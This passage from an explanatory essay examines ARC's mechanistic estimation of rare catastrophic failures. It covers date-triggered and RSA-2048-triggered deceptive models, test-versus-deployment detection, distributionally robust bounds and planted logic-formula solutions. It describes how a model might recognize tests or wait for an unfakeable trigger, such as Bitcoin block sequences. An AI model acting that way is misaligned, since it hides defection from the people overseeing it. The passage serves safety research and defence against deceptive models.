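A probability of 10⁻⁹ is 31 orders of magnitude higher than the 10⁻⁴⁰ in the earlier example of a catastrophe that needs 20 independent features. A deceptive model would therefore stand out clearly from a benign one with an accident rate of 10⁻⁴⁰. If the three details fill separate blanks, the developer may even be able to produce a defection by taking one article that set off each detector, copying the relevant details into a single article, and running the model on it. Hilton's method is meant for harder cases, in which the developer can see what would happen if all the detectors fired but doesn't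 know what would make each one fire.

A model could check more details. With 14 independent detectors that each fire one time in 1,000, the estimate falls to 10⁻⁴², below the accident rate of 10⁻⁴⁰, so the deliberate defection would no longer stand out. If the developer's lists of guesses were good enough for each detector to fire one time in ten, the estimate would rise to 10⁻¹⁴.

Some evidence suggests that researchers can find related detectors. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's internal values, could separate test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. However, researchers train such a probe on labeled examples of both kinds, and nobody has genuine articles from 2032. Fake articles may not help, because the model's detectors might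 not fire on them if they are unconvincing.

### Other ways to widen the distribution

The Alignment Research Center suggests several other ways to make D wider, but each makes it less realistic. The simplest is to add noise to the training inputs, but random changes are rarely consistent with one another. Suppose 20 particular word changes would turn a 2026 article into a convincing one from 2032, and the noise replaces each word with probability 1%, choosing the new word at random from 50,000. The probability of making all 20 changes is (2 × 10⁻⁷)²⁰, or about 10⁻¹³⁴.

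With enough noise, D becomes the uniform distribution over all inputs. ARC concedes that the catastrophic inputs in this distribution may be highly unrealistic and may represent only a small fraction of those a model would meet in practice. ARC still thinks that making a model safer on random inputs might make it safer in use. This is plausible for accidental failures but less so for the 2032 model, because a page of random text gives it no evidence about the year.

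A developer could get more realistic inputs by having another AI system modify the training inputs or write dangerous situations from scratch. Such a system turns random noise into documents, so it also defines a distribution. The developer can then estimate the probability of a catastrophe over everything the system might write, without needing it to produce a catastrophic input.

One drawback of generated text is that it can carry traces of its source. *EvalDetectBench* found that the identity of the model behind a real-use transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in how test-like other models judged it. The effect remained when a different model regenerated the last nine messages. An AI that writes articles about 2032 may leave similar traces, and the model could learn to recognize them.

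This approach also makes the estimator's job harder, because it has to account for the system that writes the articles as well as the model that reads them. Developers train that system on real-world data too. In the comments on Matolcsi's essay *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), one participant concludes that the approach just "passes the buck" to explaining the system that writes the articles.

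A red team's process also defines an input distribution, so ARC asks how likely that process was to find a failure, even if it found none.

Human experts can write much more realistic articles than random noise, but nobody can write down their thinking as a distribution for a mechanistic estimator to analyze. Giving the estimator a list of their articles doesn't help, because the developer could get the exact failure rate on that list by running the model on every article, and the rate would be zero if the experts had found no failures. An automated red team is easier to describe exactly, although its articles may be less convincing.

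In relaxed adversarial training, the developer can also adjust the distribution D to raise the estimated probability of catastrophe, then train the model to lower it. Matolcsi considers this use of the estimates promising and thinks researchers could usefully try it with much simpler tools than ARC has in mind. But he expects it to be very hard to describe a complex distribution in which every sample is realistic. He thinks it is even harder to predict, without being able to identify a single example, that the model might misbehave somewhere in that distribution.

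Matolcsi adds that the estimator must be very reliable, since training might otherwise teach the model to lower the estimate without becoming safer. Researchers have not yet tested any of this on realistic text. In the language-model experiments that Hilton describes, the researchers drew each token (a word or part of a word) independently of the others, so the resulting text does not resemble a news article.

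### Correlations that are not in the model

Assuming independence is a bigger problem when the developer wants to know how often a failure will happen in real use. Matolcsi imagines a model that behaves catastrophically whenever a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. In 10,000 sampled prompts, each property appears twice. If the properties are independent, the probability that a prompt has all three is (2/10,000)³, or 8 × 10⁻¹².

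But people who write unkind prompts may also tend to write untrue ones. If half of the prompts with any one property had all three, the true probability would be one in 10,000. A sample of 10,000 prompts would have about a 37% chance of containing no prompt with all three, so it cannot be used to distinguish reliably between two probabilities that differ by a factor of more than ten million. Studying the model may not help either, because the correlation comes from the people who write the prompts.

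The correlation is even stronger in the 2032 example. A real article from that year would have the right president, prices and phones, so all three detectors would fire. The model would defect almost every time, although the estimate was 10⁻⁹. That estimate would still be correct over the developer's D, because the developer filled in the blanks independently. It would be useless as a forecast of the model's behavior in 2032, but it would still reveal a route to catastrophe that a benign model lacks. The correlation objection therefore damages forecasts of real failure rates much more than it damages estimates that the developer uses for selection or training.

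ARC answers that an estimator only needs as much information as the model has, which is also its answer for future inputs. If the model has learned that unkind prompts are often untrue, that information is somewhere in its weights, and a good estimator should find it. Matolcsi considers this standard reasonable but doubts that it would help with ordinary forecasting, because a model usually has no information about how often prompts will trigger some odd misbehavior. He also writes that after a year at ARC he still could not explain what one version of the standard meant.

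The standard seems better suited to a deceptive model, because a model that plans to act in 2032 presumably expects the signs of that year to appear together. Its weights might then contain the correlation that the estimator needs. But Matolcsi points out that a model's belief about when its signal will come would be found in its planning, and that analyzing a distribution of inputs may not reveal it. Extracting that belief is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which means finding out a model's beliefs when it may be unwilling to reveal them.

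A researcher who had returned to ARC gave a more specific answer in a 2026 comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. ARC would learn simple facts about the input data, take them as given, and explain the model's behavior from its internal computation. For example, the fact that "Obama" usually follows "Barack" is simple enough to accept without explanation. But the claim that a model always behaves nicely when asked is about as complicated as the model itself, so the estimator would have to explain it.

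With enough data, this approach could learn that unkind prompts tend to be untrue, but it could not learn much from two examples of each. Data from before 2032 also can't show directly what articles from that year will have in common. The researcher is optimistic about the approach but says ARC has given it less attention than the rest of its plan.

### Why a date may be easier to reach than a factorization

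The developer still has to think of the right kind of situation. At Hilton's talk, an audience member asked how anyone would find a distribution that contains the trigger, and mentioned ice cream, an example from the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. People turned out to love ice cream, but nobody could have predicted that it would have to be frozen. Hilton answered with the example of randomizing the president's name. He had already acknowledged that his approach, like any adversarial training, requires the developer to "come up with plausible situations". A future date is an obvious candidate. If the trigger were instead access to a bank's payment system, randomized news articles would probably miss it.

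A developer who suspects a date is in a fairly good position, because the model also has no information about what 2032 will be like. It can't compare the president's name with the true answer, so it can only check whether the article is plausible and consistent, and a fake article could pass. By contrast, a model triggered by the factors of RSA-2048 can check them with certainty, so a plausible guess won't trigger it. The developer can also learn about the date check one detail at a time, since each detector fires on some of the sampled articles. A check for the factors would almost certainly fail on every sample, so the developer would need something like Hilton's implicit distributions, which define inputs by a property even though nobody knows how to produce inputs that have it.

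A model could require proof of the date that is almost as hard to fake as a factorization. For example, each block in Bitcoin's public ledger has a timestamp and a hash that starts with a long string of zeros. Bitcoin miners worldwide together take about ten minutes on average to find each block. A long sequence of blocks running up to 2032 would be easy to check with a short program but practically impossible to fake in advance. If the model defected only when it saw such a sequence, randomizing names and prices would not help the developer.

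## The worst case over a set of input distributions

A developer who randomizes names, prices and dates still has to choose each new distribution by hand. When someone asked Hilton why the probability of catastrophe on an ordinary distribution should be evidence about the probability on an adversarial one, he wasn't sure he had a good answer. A more systematic approach, from statistics, is to keep one reference distribution, P, and bound the failure probability over every distribution close to it.

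### Distributionally robust optimization

This idea comes from distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which looks for decisions that work well even when the probabilities are uncertain. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024), a survey of the field, traces it to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand. In 2013, Aharon Ben-Tal and colleagues instead considered all distributions in a neighborhood of a reference distribution, which usually comes from historical data. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) defined the neighborhood by how far probability has to move to turn the reference distribution into another. In each case, the decision-maker picks the option whose worst expected loss over the set of distributions is lowest.

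If the model is already trained, only the worst distribution remains to be found. Let A be the set of inputs on which the catastrophe detector C flags the model's output, and let p be the probability of A under P. The quantity of interest is

sup Q(A), over all Q in U,

where U is the chosen set of distributions around P, and the supremum (sup) is the smallest number that Q(A) never exceeds. If the distribution of inputs after release belongs to U, the true failure rate cannot be higher than this. If it lies outside U, the bound says nothing about it.

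### Capping the density ratio

The simplest set contains every Q that makes no input more than k times as likely as it is under P, so Q(A) is at most kp. If kp is at most 1, Q(A) reaches this limit when every failing input is k times as likely as under P and the probabilities of all other inputs are scaled down. The worst case is therefore kp, or 1 if kp is greater than 1.

With k = 10⁶ and p = 10⁻⁹, the worst case is one in 1,000. The developer is assuming that no kind of input will become more than a million times as common as it was under P.

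### Capping the Kullback-Leibler divergence

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of Q from P, measured in nats, is the average of ln(Q(x)/P(x)) over inputs drawn from Q. A KL ball of radius r contains every Q whose divergence from P is at most r. Suppose one request in 148 concerns bridges. If users started asking only about bridges and the mix of bridge questions stayed the same, the divergence would be ln 148, or about 5 nats. Because the radius limits only an average, a small share of inputs can become vastly more common within the ball.

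To find the worst case, suppose that Q gives the failing inputs a total probability of q. The divergence then splits into three parts:

KL(Q‖P) = d(q, p) + q × KL(Q₁‖P₁) + (1 − q) × KL(Q₀‖P₀).

Here Q₁ and P₁ are the two distributions conditioned on failure, Q₀ and P₀ are the same distributions conditioned on no failure, and

d(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

is the binary divergence, which compares only the two failure probabilities. The other two terms are never negative, and they are zero if Q₁ = P₁ and Q₀ = P₀. The Q that achieves a given q at the lowest divergence therefore draws from P conditioned on failure with probability q, and from P conditioned on no failure otherwise. Its divergence is exactly d(q, p).

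As q rises from p to 1, d(q, p) rises from 0 to ln(1/p). The worst case is therefore the largest q with d(q, p) at most r, which is 1 if r is at least ln(1/p). *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) solves the same equation to find the worst-case probability that a simple system stays in its current state.

The following table gives the worst case for several values of p, most of them from earlier examples.

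| Failure probability under P | Example | Worst case, ratio cap k = 10⁶ | Worst case, KL radius r = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | Three independent date checks all pass | 10⁻³ | 0.27 |
| 10⁻¹² | A deceptive model mistakes one test in a trillion for a real opportunity | 10⁻⁶ | 0.20 |
| 10⁻⁴⁰ | A benign model fails by accident | 10⁻³⁴ | 0.057 |
| 10⁻³⁰⁵ | A random guess gives the factors of RSA-2048 | 10⁻²⁹⁹ | 0.007 |
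| 0 | The trigger is missing from last year's archive | 0 | 0 |

### What the two sets imply

The developer's verdict depends heavily on the set of input distributions. The RSA-2048 model looks safe under the ratio cap, but under the KL ball it might fail on seven inputs in 1,000.

Neither answer is right in general, because a change in the world can be large by one measure and small by the other. Suppose somebody publishes the factors and they then appear in one input in a million. This makes them about 10²⁹⁹ times as common as under random guessing, which exceeds any reasonable cap on the ratio. But the KL divergence is only about 0.0007 nats, because so few inputs change. Now suppose 2032 arrives and every news article passes all three date checks, which only one in a billion did under P. The ratio is 10⁹, far smaller than for RSA-2048, but the divergence is at least 20.7 nats. A KL ball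 of radius 5 therefore covers the publication of the factors but not the arrival of 2032.

The KL worst case has the advantage that it needs only a rough estimate of p. For very small p, it is approximately

q ≈ (r + H(q)) / ln(1/p),

where H(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q), which is never more than about 0.69. Only the logarithm of p matters, so confusing 10⁻¹² with 10⁻⁹ changes the answer from 0.20 to 0.27. In their experiments, Wu and Hilton scored estimators with a loss that depends only on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate. They got qualitatively identical results with squared error in the logarithm, which is close to what a KL bound requires.

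An estimate of zero is a much worse mistake, because a KL bound would turn it into a worst case of zero, even if the true probability were 10⁻⁹ and the true worst case were 27%. Wu and Hilton's methods often returned zero for rare outputs, and the researchers had to adjust the estimates before scoring them.

The insensitivity to p also means that the KL bound is low only when p is extremely small. As Kuhn and colleagues note, Zhaolin Hu and Jeff Hong showed that limiting the failure probability over a KL ball is equivalent to setting a stricter limit under P alone. With r = 5, keeping the worst case below 1% requires p to be below about 10⁻²²⁰, and keeping it below one in a million requires p to be below about 10⁻²¹⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰. The benign model in the table has an accident rate of 10⁻⁴⁰, so it would fail both requirements.

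Neither set helps the developer tell a deceptive model from a benign one. Both worst cases depend on the model only through p, and a higher p never gives a lower worst case, so neither can reverse the ranking of two models by p. Accidental failures can also hide a trigger in both worst cases, as they can in p. If a model fails by accident with probability 10⁻⁴⁰ and also defects when given the factors of RSA-2048, its KL worst case is 0.057 whether or not the developer removes the defection.

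### Inputs outside the support

The last row of the table is zero under both sets because neither allows Q to give any probability to an input that has none under P. In one set, k times zero is still zero, and in the other, the KL divergence would be infinite. If P is an archive of last year's requests, the worst Q can only change how often each archived request appears.

A small change to P can therefore have a large effect on the worst case. Suppose the archive contains no failing inputs, and the developer replaces 0.1% of it with project descriptions that contain random guesses at the factors. The failure probability rises from zero to about 10⁻³⁰⁸. Under the ratio cap, the worst case is still negligible, at 10⁻³⁰², but under the KL ball it rises from zero to about 0.7%. Adding these guesses is another way of widening D by hand, and to do it the developer must already suspect the trigger.

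Some other sets automatically include distributions that produce unseen inputs. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Within a total variation distance of 0.01, Q can move 1% of the probability to any input, so the worst case is p + 0.01 for every model that has at least one failing input. Swapping P and Q in the KL divergence also allows unseen inputs, but with a radius of 5 nats, Q can put more than 99% of its probability on a single one. Both bounds account for the trigger, but each is nearly the same for almost any model, because nearly every model probably fails on some strange input.

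### Measuring how far probability has to move

A Wasserstein ball can also include distributions that give probability to unseen inputs, but they can give more to nearby inputs than to distant ones. The developer first chooses a distance between inputs, such as the number of words one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. The Wasserstein distance between P and Q is then the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn P into Q. Kuhn and colleagues compare this to reshaping one pile of sand into another with as little work as possible. The ball contains every Q whose Wasserstein distance from P is at most a chosen limit δ.

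Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, adopted such distances partly to escape the support restriction of KL. They also derived a formula for worst-case probabilities. Let c(x, A) be the distance from input x to the nearest failing input. The worst case is

min over λ ≥ 0 of { λδ + E[max(0, 1 − λ c(x, A))] },

where E is the average over inputs drawn from P. In practice, the worst Q first moves the inputs closest to failure and continues outward until it has spent the budget. The result is often just the probability, under P, of being within a certain distance of a failing input. With a finite archive, the budget may run out partway through a group of texts at the same distance, so that Q can move only some of them.

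Suppose none of the archived requests makes the model fail, but one in 1,000 is 20 word edits away from a request that does, and the rest are at least 200 edits away. The limit is an average of 0.01 edits per request. Turning all of the closer requests into failing ones would take an average of 0.02, so the limit allows half of them to be changed, and the worst-case failure rate is one in 2,000. Under a ratio cap or a KL ball, it would be zero.

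### Why the distance between texts matters so much

A limit on edit distance also allows distributions in which some inputs contain a factor of RSA-2048. Each factor has 309 digits, so adding one to a project description takes 309 character insertions. If the limit is an average of one character edit per description, Q can add a factor to at least one description in 309. The worst case is then at least 0.3%, however hard the factors are to find.

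But edit distance also exaggerates the danger of triggers that will never occur, because it measures how much text has to change, not how hard it is to find the right change. One example is the model that misbehaves only when the SHA-512 hash of its input is all zeros. There are about 10¹⁷⁸ ways to add 90 printable characters to a text and only about 10¹⁵⁴ possible hashes, so some addition almost certainly produces the all-zero hash. With the same budget, the worst case is at least 1.1%, more than three times the lower bound for RSA-2048.

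A developer could instead measure distance by meaning, for example by comparing a neural network's internal representations of two texts. A network that can't recognize the factors would probably treat them like any other long numbers, so a description containing them would be very close to one with random digits. If the developer used the suspect model's own representations, the model's check for the factors might place the description containing them far from the other one and outside the ball. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the chosen distance may not match human judgments of similarity, and that the kind of set matters as well as its radius.

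The formula also requires the distance to the nearest failing input, which the developer usually doesn't know. The developer can instead prove that no failing input lies within a certain distance. *CluCERT* (2025) calculates such a distance for text classifiers, as the number of tokens that an adversary can replace without changing the prediction. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, describes a related method, LipsLev, which trains convolutional text classifiers whose scores change by at most a fixed amount per edit.

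A certificate of this kind would directly give a Wasserstein bound. Suppose a proof shows that, for 99% of texts in P, changing up to five words can never cause a failure. Moving any of those texts into A then takes at least six changes. With a budget of 0.1 changes per text, at most 0.1/6 of the probability can move from these texts into A, so the worst case is at most 0.01 + 0.017, or about 2.7%. This bound covers even inputs that nobody has sampled. But if every news article in 2032 differs from every 2026 article by at least 20 words, the budget has to be at least 20 and the bound becomes useless.

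### Applications to language models

Most recent work that applies DRO to language models concerns human preferences. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) trains a model for the worst case in a KL or Wasserstein ball around a set of human comparisons between answers. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) also considers a chi-squared set. These methods protect against training a model on one group's preferences and then using it to serve another, but they do not bound the probability of a catastrophic output.

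Other work studies changes in the inputs or tasks. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) bounds a model's performance in a new domain when the developer cannot observe everything that has changed. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) studies a Wasserstein ball of tasks that a model learns from examples in its prompt. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) proves a result very similar to the ratio cap. For random disturbances of a model's input, the true failure probability is at most k times the failure probability under a simple reference distribution, plus ε, the probability of a disturbance outside the region that the reference covers. If k = 10⁶, ε = 10⁻⁴ and the reference contains no failures, the bound is 10⁻⁴ instead of zero. This better reflects the risk of a trigger missing from the reference, but the developer has to know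 ε.

No formula gives the size of the set. In ordinary distributionally robust optimization, the developer can shrink the set as more data arrives, because the only uncertainty is about the distribution that produced the data. Here the developer must also allow for future changes in the inputs, and collecting more of last year's requests does not show how much next year's will differ. The best available evidence is how much inputs have changed before. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) finds that larger natural shifts in prompts are associated with worse performance after release, although few public datasets record when users wrote their prompts.

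Many certificates for language models cover only one input distribution or one prompt, rather than a set of distributions. *BEAVER* (2025) draws 300 prompts per task from a fixed distribution and concludes with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the adversarial contexts in its privacy test are risky for each of five models. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) certifies the error rate of a model that judges whether answers are safe, but the certificate must be recalculated if the distribution of prompts changes. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) bounds the probability of a harmful answer to a single prompt.

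None of these papers concerns triggered defection. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) comes closer, because an attacker can plant a backdoor by altering training data. It builds on a method that splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each, and has the models vote on the answer. If the leading answer has 70 votes and the next has 20, an attacker would have to alter at least 25 training examples to change the result. But this guarantee covers one particular input and assumes that the danger comes from a limited number of altered examples. If ordinary training produced the same deceptive aims in most of the models, those models would vote for the same defection.

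*Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) avoids choosing an input distribution by bounding the model's outputs. It aims to keep a model on its intended subject, and limits the probability of a forbidden response whatever the prompt. It caps how many times more likely a response can be from the model than in a distribution of on-topic text. For example, if a certain doomsday plan had probability 10⁻⁴⁰ in on-topic text and the cap were 10⁶, the model could produce that plan with a probability of at most 10⁻³⁴, even if the prompt contained the factors of RSA-2048.

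The method has two weaknesses as a defense against deception. First, there are too many forbidden responses to add up their probabilities, so the paper considers only the worst single one, estimated from a finite sample. Second, the bound is weak against catastrophic advice that reads like ordinary work. A subtly flawed dam design is on-topic text for an engineering assistant, so the bound on its probability could be far too high to offer any protection.

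## The model that waits for a solution to a logic formula

Worst-case bounds over a set of distributions all start from the failure probability under one reference distribution. That probability can be infeasible to compute even when the distribution is simple and includes every possible trigger. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives the example of a model that behaves catastrophically whenever its input satisfies a particular logic formula, of a type called 3-CNF.

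The variables in a 3-CNF formula are each either true or false. A literal is a variable or its negation, such as x₁ or not x₃. A clause joins three literals with "or", so it is true if at least one of them is true. The formula joins its clauses with "and", so it is true only if every clause is. ARC's example has five variables and three clauses:

(x₁ or not x₃ or x₄) and (not x₂ or x₃ or not x₅) and (x₂ or not x₄ or x₅).

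Of the 32 ways to set the five variables, 20 make this formula true. Suppose the model M reads an assignment of the variables as its input, and D sets each variable by a fair coin flip. M then defects with probability 20/32, or 5/8. In general, with n variables, the failure probability is the number of solutions divided by 2ⁿ.

With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ assignments, too many to list. A proposed solution is quick to check, but computer scientists widely believe that no method can quickly find one for every formula. They also believe that even approximating the number of solutions is infeasible in the worst case. A neural network can evaluate a formula, so an estimator that was accurate for every network would have to count the solutions of every formula. ARC doesn't expect to build such an estimator, but it hopes for estimates good enough to expose a model that deliberately acts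 catastrophically.

### The estimate for a random formula

A clause with three different variables is false for only one of the eight ways to set them, so a random assignment satisfies it with probability 7/8. If the formula's m clauses are independent, a random assignment satisfies all of them with probability (7/8)ᵐ. For ARC's small example this gives 0.67, slightly above the true 0.625. The clauses in that example are not independent. Each pair shares a variable that one clause negates and the other doesn't, so two clauses can never fail together.

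For a formula with 100 variables and 600 clauses, the independence estimate is (7/8)⁶⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵. Multiplying by the number of assignments gives about 2 × 10⁻⁵ expected solutions. If somebody picked the clauses at random, the chance that the formula has any solution is therefore at most about one in 50,000. Current software could quickly determine whether a formula of this size has a solution, but the same arithmetic applies to formulas too large to solve.

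The failure probability averaged over random formulas is exactly (7/8)ᵐ, but this is wrong for nearly every individual formula, since most have a failure probability of zero and a few have one far higher than the average. An estimator that can't tell these formulas apart can't give a better estimate than (7/8)ᵐ.

The estimate can be improved when the formula is lopsided, for example when plain variables outnumber negated ones. Assignments with many true variables then tend to satisfy many clauses at once, so (7/8)ᵐ is too low. ARC's correction treats clauses as independent only among assignments with the same number of true variables. If a share t of the variables is true, the clause "x₁ or not x₃ or x₄" fails with probability about (1 − t) × t × (1 − t). For each possible number of true variables, the estimator multiplies the success probabilities of all the clauses. It then averages these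 products, weighting each by how often a random assignment has that number of true variables.

A single lopsided variable can also change the estimate. If one variable appears in 20 clauses and is never negated, setting it to true satisfies all 20 and leaves only 580 to satisfy. Accounting for this raises the estimate about sevenfold. Combining such corrections for all the variables is harder. ARC suggests linear regression, which lowers the average squared error over random formulas but can return estimates below zero or above one.

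### A planted solution

Suppose instead that somebody built the formula so that exactly one assignment satisfies it. The true failure probability is then 2⁻¹⁰⁰ (about 7.9 × 10⁻³¹), roughly 50,000 times the independence estimate. For such a formula with 1,000 variables and 6,000 clauses, the estimate would be too low by a factor of about 10⁴⁷.

The estimate fails because it assumes a random formula, but somebody selected this one, and selection often leaves traces. A simple way to plant a solution is to choose an assignment, generate random clauses and discard every clause that the assignment makes false. The three literals in a clause can be plain or negated in eight ways, and seven of these survive. Across those seven, the planted assignment makes 12 of the 21 literals true, so literals agree with the solution 4/7 of the time rather than half. In a formula with 100 variables and 600 clauses,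 each variable appears about 18 times, and guessing its value from whichever form is more common would be right for about 73 variables.

If the planted assignment makes every variable true, ARC's first correction fully accounts for it. Every surviving clause contains at least one plain variable, so all 600 clauses hold when all 100 variables are true. That assignment alone adds 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to the estimate.

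A more careful planter could also discard clauses in which all three literals agree with the solution. On average, exactly half of the remaining literals would then agree with it, so counting how often each variable appears plain or negated would reveal nothing about the solution. A subtler trace would remain, because in two thirds of the pairs of literals from the same clause, one would agree with the solution and the other would not. Larger formulas and better hiding make such traces harder to use, and a developer who sees only the finished formula may have no practical way to tell that it has a solution.

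### Using the information that training used

ARC's main reply is that the estimator doesn't have to solve the formula if it can learn how the formula was produced. Treating a trained network as a random network would give a terrible estimate of how often it causes a catastrophe, for the same reason that (7/8)ᵐ fails on a planted formula. But training selected the network, so at least one process had the necessary information and took no longer than training. ARC hopes to run a second process alongside training. It would start with an estimate that assumes M is random, then update it with all the information that training uses to produce M.

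Knowing how the formula arose can be enough to make a reasonable estimate, even without finding its solution. ARC imagines a collection of functions on N possible inputs. Half of them return 0 on every input, and the other half return 1 on a single input. Nobody can feasibly tell which kind a given function is, so the reasonable estimate of how often a randomly drawn function returns 1 is 1/(2N). For a formula with 100 variables, that is about 3.9 × 10⁻³¹. If a solution exists, this is half the true rate, whereas the independence estimate is too low by a factor of 50,000.

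This example also rules out a natural design for an estimator, in which every estimate must be the exact failure rate over some real distribution of inputs. That requirement would keep impossible internal states out of the estimate, but the estimate could be above zero only if the distribution included an input that makes the function return 1. Since nobody can feasibly tell whether such an input exists, the estimate would generally have to be zero. ARC concludes that estimates should come from summary properties, such as averages and correlations, even if no actual distribution has exactly those properties.

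Watching training is most useful when the final result doesn't show how it was selected. In ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), Eric Neyman imagines a training algorithm that tries many random candidates until it finds an unlucky one. Similarly, training might generate random formulas and keep the first for which it finds a solution. With 100 variables and 600 clauses, this would take at least about 50,000 attempts on average. A process that watched the search could record why it stopped and pass the estimator a single fact, that this formula has a solution. The estimator would have to take that fact as given, because it may not be able to confirm it from the formula alone.

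ARC accepts this and does not require the estimator to verify the information it receives from the process that monitors training. Requiring verification could multiply the estimator's running time by a factor as large as the length of the description of the network's parameters. For a model with a trillion parameters, that factor could be at least a trillion.

The reply relies on what ARC calls the no-coincidence principle, which says that a surprising fact about a computation should have a reason. A random formula that happens to have a solution is not a counterexample, because a few such formulas should exist by chance. Matolcsi offers a harder case, the Hadamard conjecture. It says that for every multiple of four, there is a square grid with that many rows, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Mathematicians expect the conjecture to be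 true, but Matolcsi reports that ARC could not find a simple argument for why it should be. If it is true and has no such explanation, the principle fails for at least one simple statement. That wouldn't show that deceptive behavior can lack an explanation, but it would weaken the case for assuming it always has one.

### What the model knows

This reply relies on the idea that an estimator needs only as much information as the model has, a standard ARC also applies to the 2032 model. Matolcsi distinguishes two possible meanings of this standard and objects to both.

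One meaning concerns information that training builds into the network. ARC researchers sometimes said that the estimator should know what SGD knows. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the standard method of training a network through many small adjustments. It has no beliefs in the ordinary sense, so the phrase needs a definition. Matolcsi could not explain this version of the standard.

Matolcsi tests the idea by asking how likely ChatGPT is, when prompted with ten random English words, to write at least 100 words and end with "I want to kill you". A story could reach that ending in a huge number of unlikely ways, and Matolcsi considers their total probability impossible to estimate reliably. Training didn't require the model to store the answer. If the standard is what SGD has learned, it isn't clear whether the estimator should answer this question well, badly or not at all.

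A defender of ARC's plan replied in the comments that training faces a similar problem and solves it. A network memorizes that "Obama" follows "Barack" but learns a general rule for falling apples and falling pears, and the training objective produces this difference without anyone specifying it. A suitable objective for explanations might likewise accept a fact as basic, needing no further explanation, only if training does. A model's deception would not be a basic fact, because it results from the model's aims and reasoning, so the explanation would have to include them.

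Matolcsi was not persuaded. He could see why training, which rewards good performance, would give a model a useful picture of the world. But he thought that an explanation covering a deceptive model's hidden aims would not necessarily be simpler or account better for the model's performance. He saw no reason for an automatic search for explanations to spend effort on those aims while ignoring countless other details.

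By 2026, the ARC researcher who had returned to the organization thought this part of the dispute had become clearer. ARC had previously been willing to treat some logical facts as brute observations, such as a chess queen being worth nine pawns. The researcher found this worrying, because "the model tells the truth" could then count as a brute observation too. ARC now aims to explain everything that happens inside a purely computational system. For example, its methods should use a chess program's structure to predict how much losing the queen lowers the program's chance of winning against a given opponent, and the prediction should be more accurate than an estimate from playing out games.

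The same comment drops the plan to divide a limited budget among the facts most worth explaining. A trillion-parameter network would get one explanation, roughly as large as the network, covering the structure it learned. The explanation would omit unstructured details, which the estimator would work out as it used more computing time. This makes the first meaning much more definite, but it also makes the goal harder, since ARC can no longer excuse a failed explanation by calling the behavior a brute fact. Matolcsi replied only that he was no longer close enough to the work to engage constructively.

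The other meaning concerns the model's own beliefs, such as the probability it assigns to its trigger appearing. Matolcsi objects, as with the 2032 model, that extracting such a belief is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

This objection is awkward for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which had hoped low-probability estimation would help with eliciting latent knowledge. The standard example is an AI that guards a diamond and could tamper with the cameras so that the diamond seems safe after a theft. Even a skilled tamperer might get caught once in a trillion attempts, so ARC proposed estimating that probability and training the AI to reduce it. If the estimate requires reading the AI's beliefs, then low-probability estimation and eliciting latent knowledge depend on each other.

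The reasoning is not fully circular, however. The diamond proposal needs only occasional mistakes on inputs that D can produce, and an estimator could in principle detect those from the AI's computation. Reading beliefs becomes necessary when the trigger depends on something that D leaves out. In the formula case, learning that a solution exists gives the correct rate of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ over random assignments, but it doesn't reveal whether somebody will find the solution and give it to the model, which is the main danger both here and with the factors of RSA-2048.

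In a 2026 account, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center tries to cover both meanings by recording facts as the model learns them. For example, a model might discover that a certain mixture of chemicals makes refrigerators work better but destroys the ozone layer, and rely on this in its plan. If the estimator received the same fact during training, its estimate of catastrophe should reflect it, even if no human knows the fact. The researcher agrees that it is loosely correct to describe this as training a second model that is honest by construction. For formulas, the record could include a solution found during training. The record would help with a future event only if it also included what the model had learned about how likely that event was.

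### The matching sampling principle

For a long time, ARC had no standard for deciding whether a mechanistic estimate was good enough. *Competing with sampling* supplied one, the matching sampling principle. This is the conjecture that a mechanistic estimator with a suitable explanation of the network can always do at least as well as naive sampling with the same computing time.

Here M includes the catastrophe detector, so it returns 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. Averaging its results on N random inputs gives an expected squared error of V/N, where V is the variance of a single result. The principle requires the estimator to do no worse on average in about the time that N runs of M take. The explanation must be no longer than a fixed multiple of the length of the network's description.

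An explanation could meet this requirement just by containing the answer. ARC therefore gives the network an extra input, called the context, which changes the question. The estimator has to be accurate on average over random contexts, and a short explanation can't contain the answers for all of them.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but Neyman illustrates what the term excludes. Suppose a rough argument suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network returns 1 on each of 100 tested inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of about 1. If there are 2ⁿ possible inputs, a mechanistic estimator would return 100/2ⁿ without a structural reason to expect the same output on the other inputs. This caution is useful against a deceptive model, because its good behavior in tests is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

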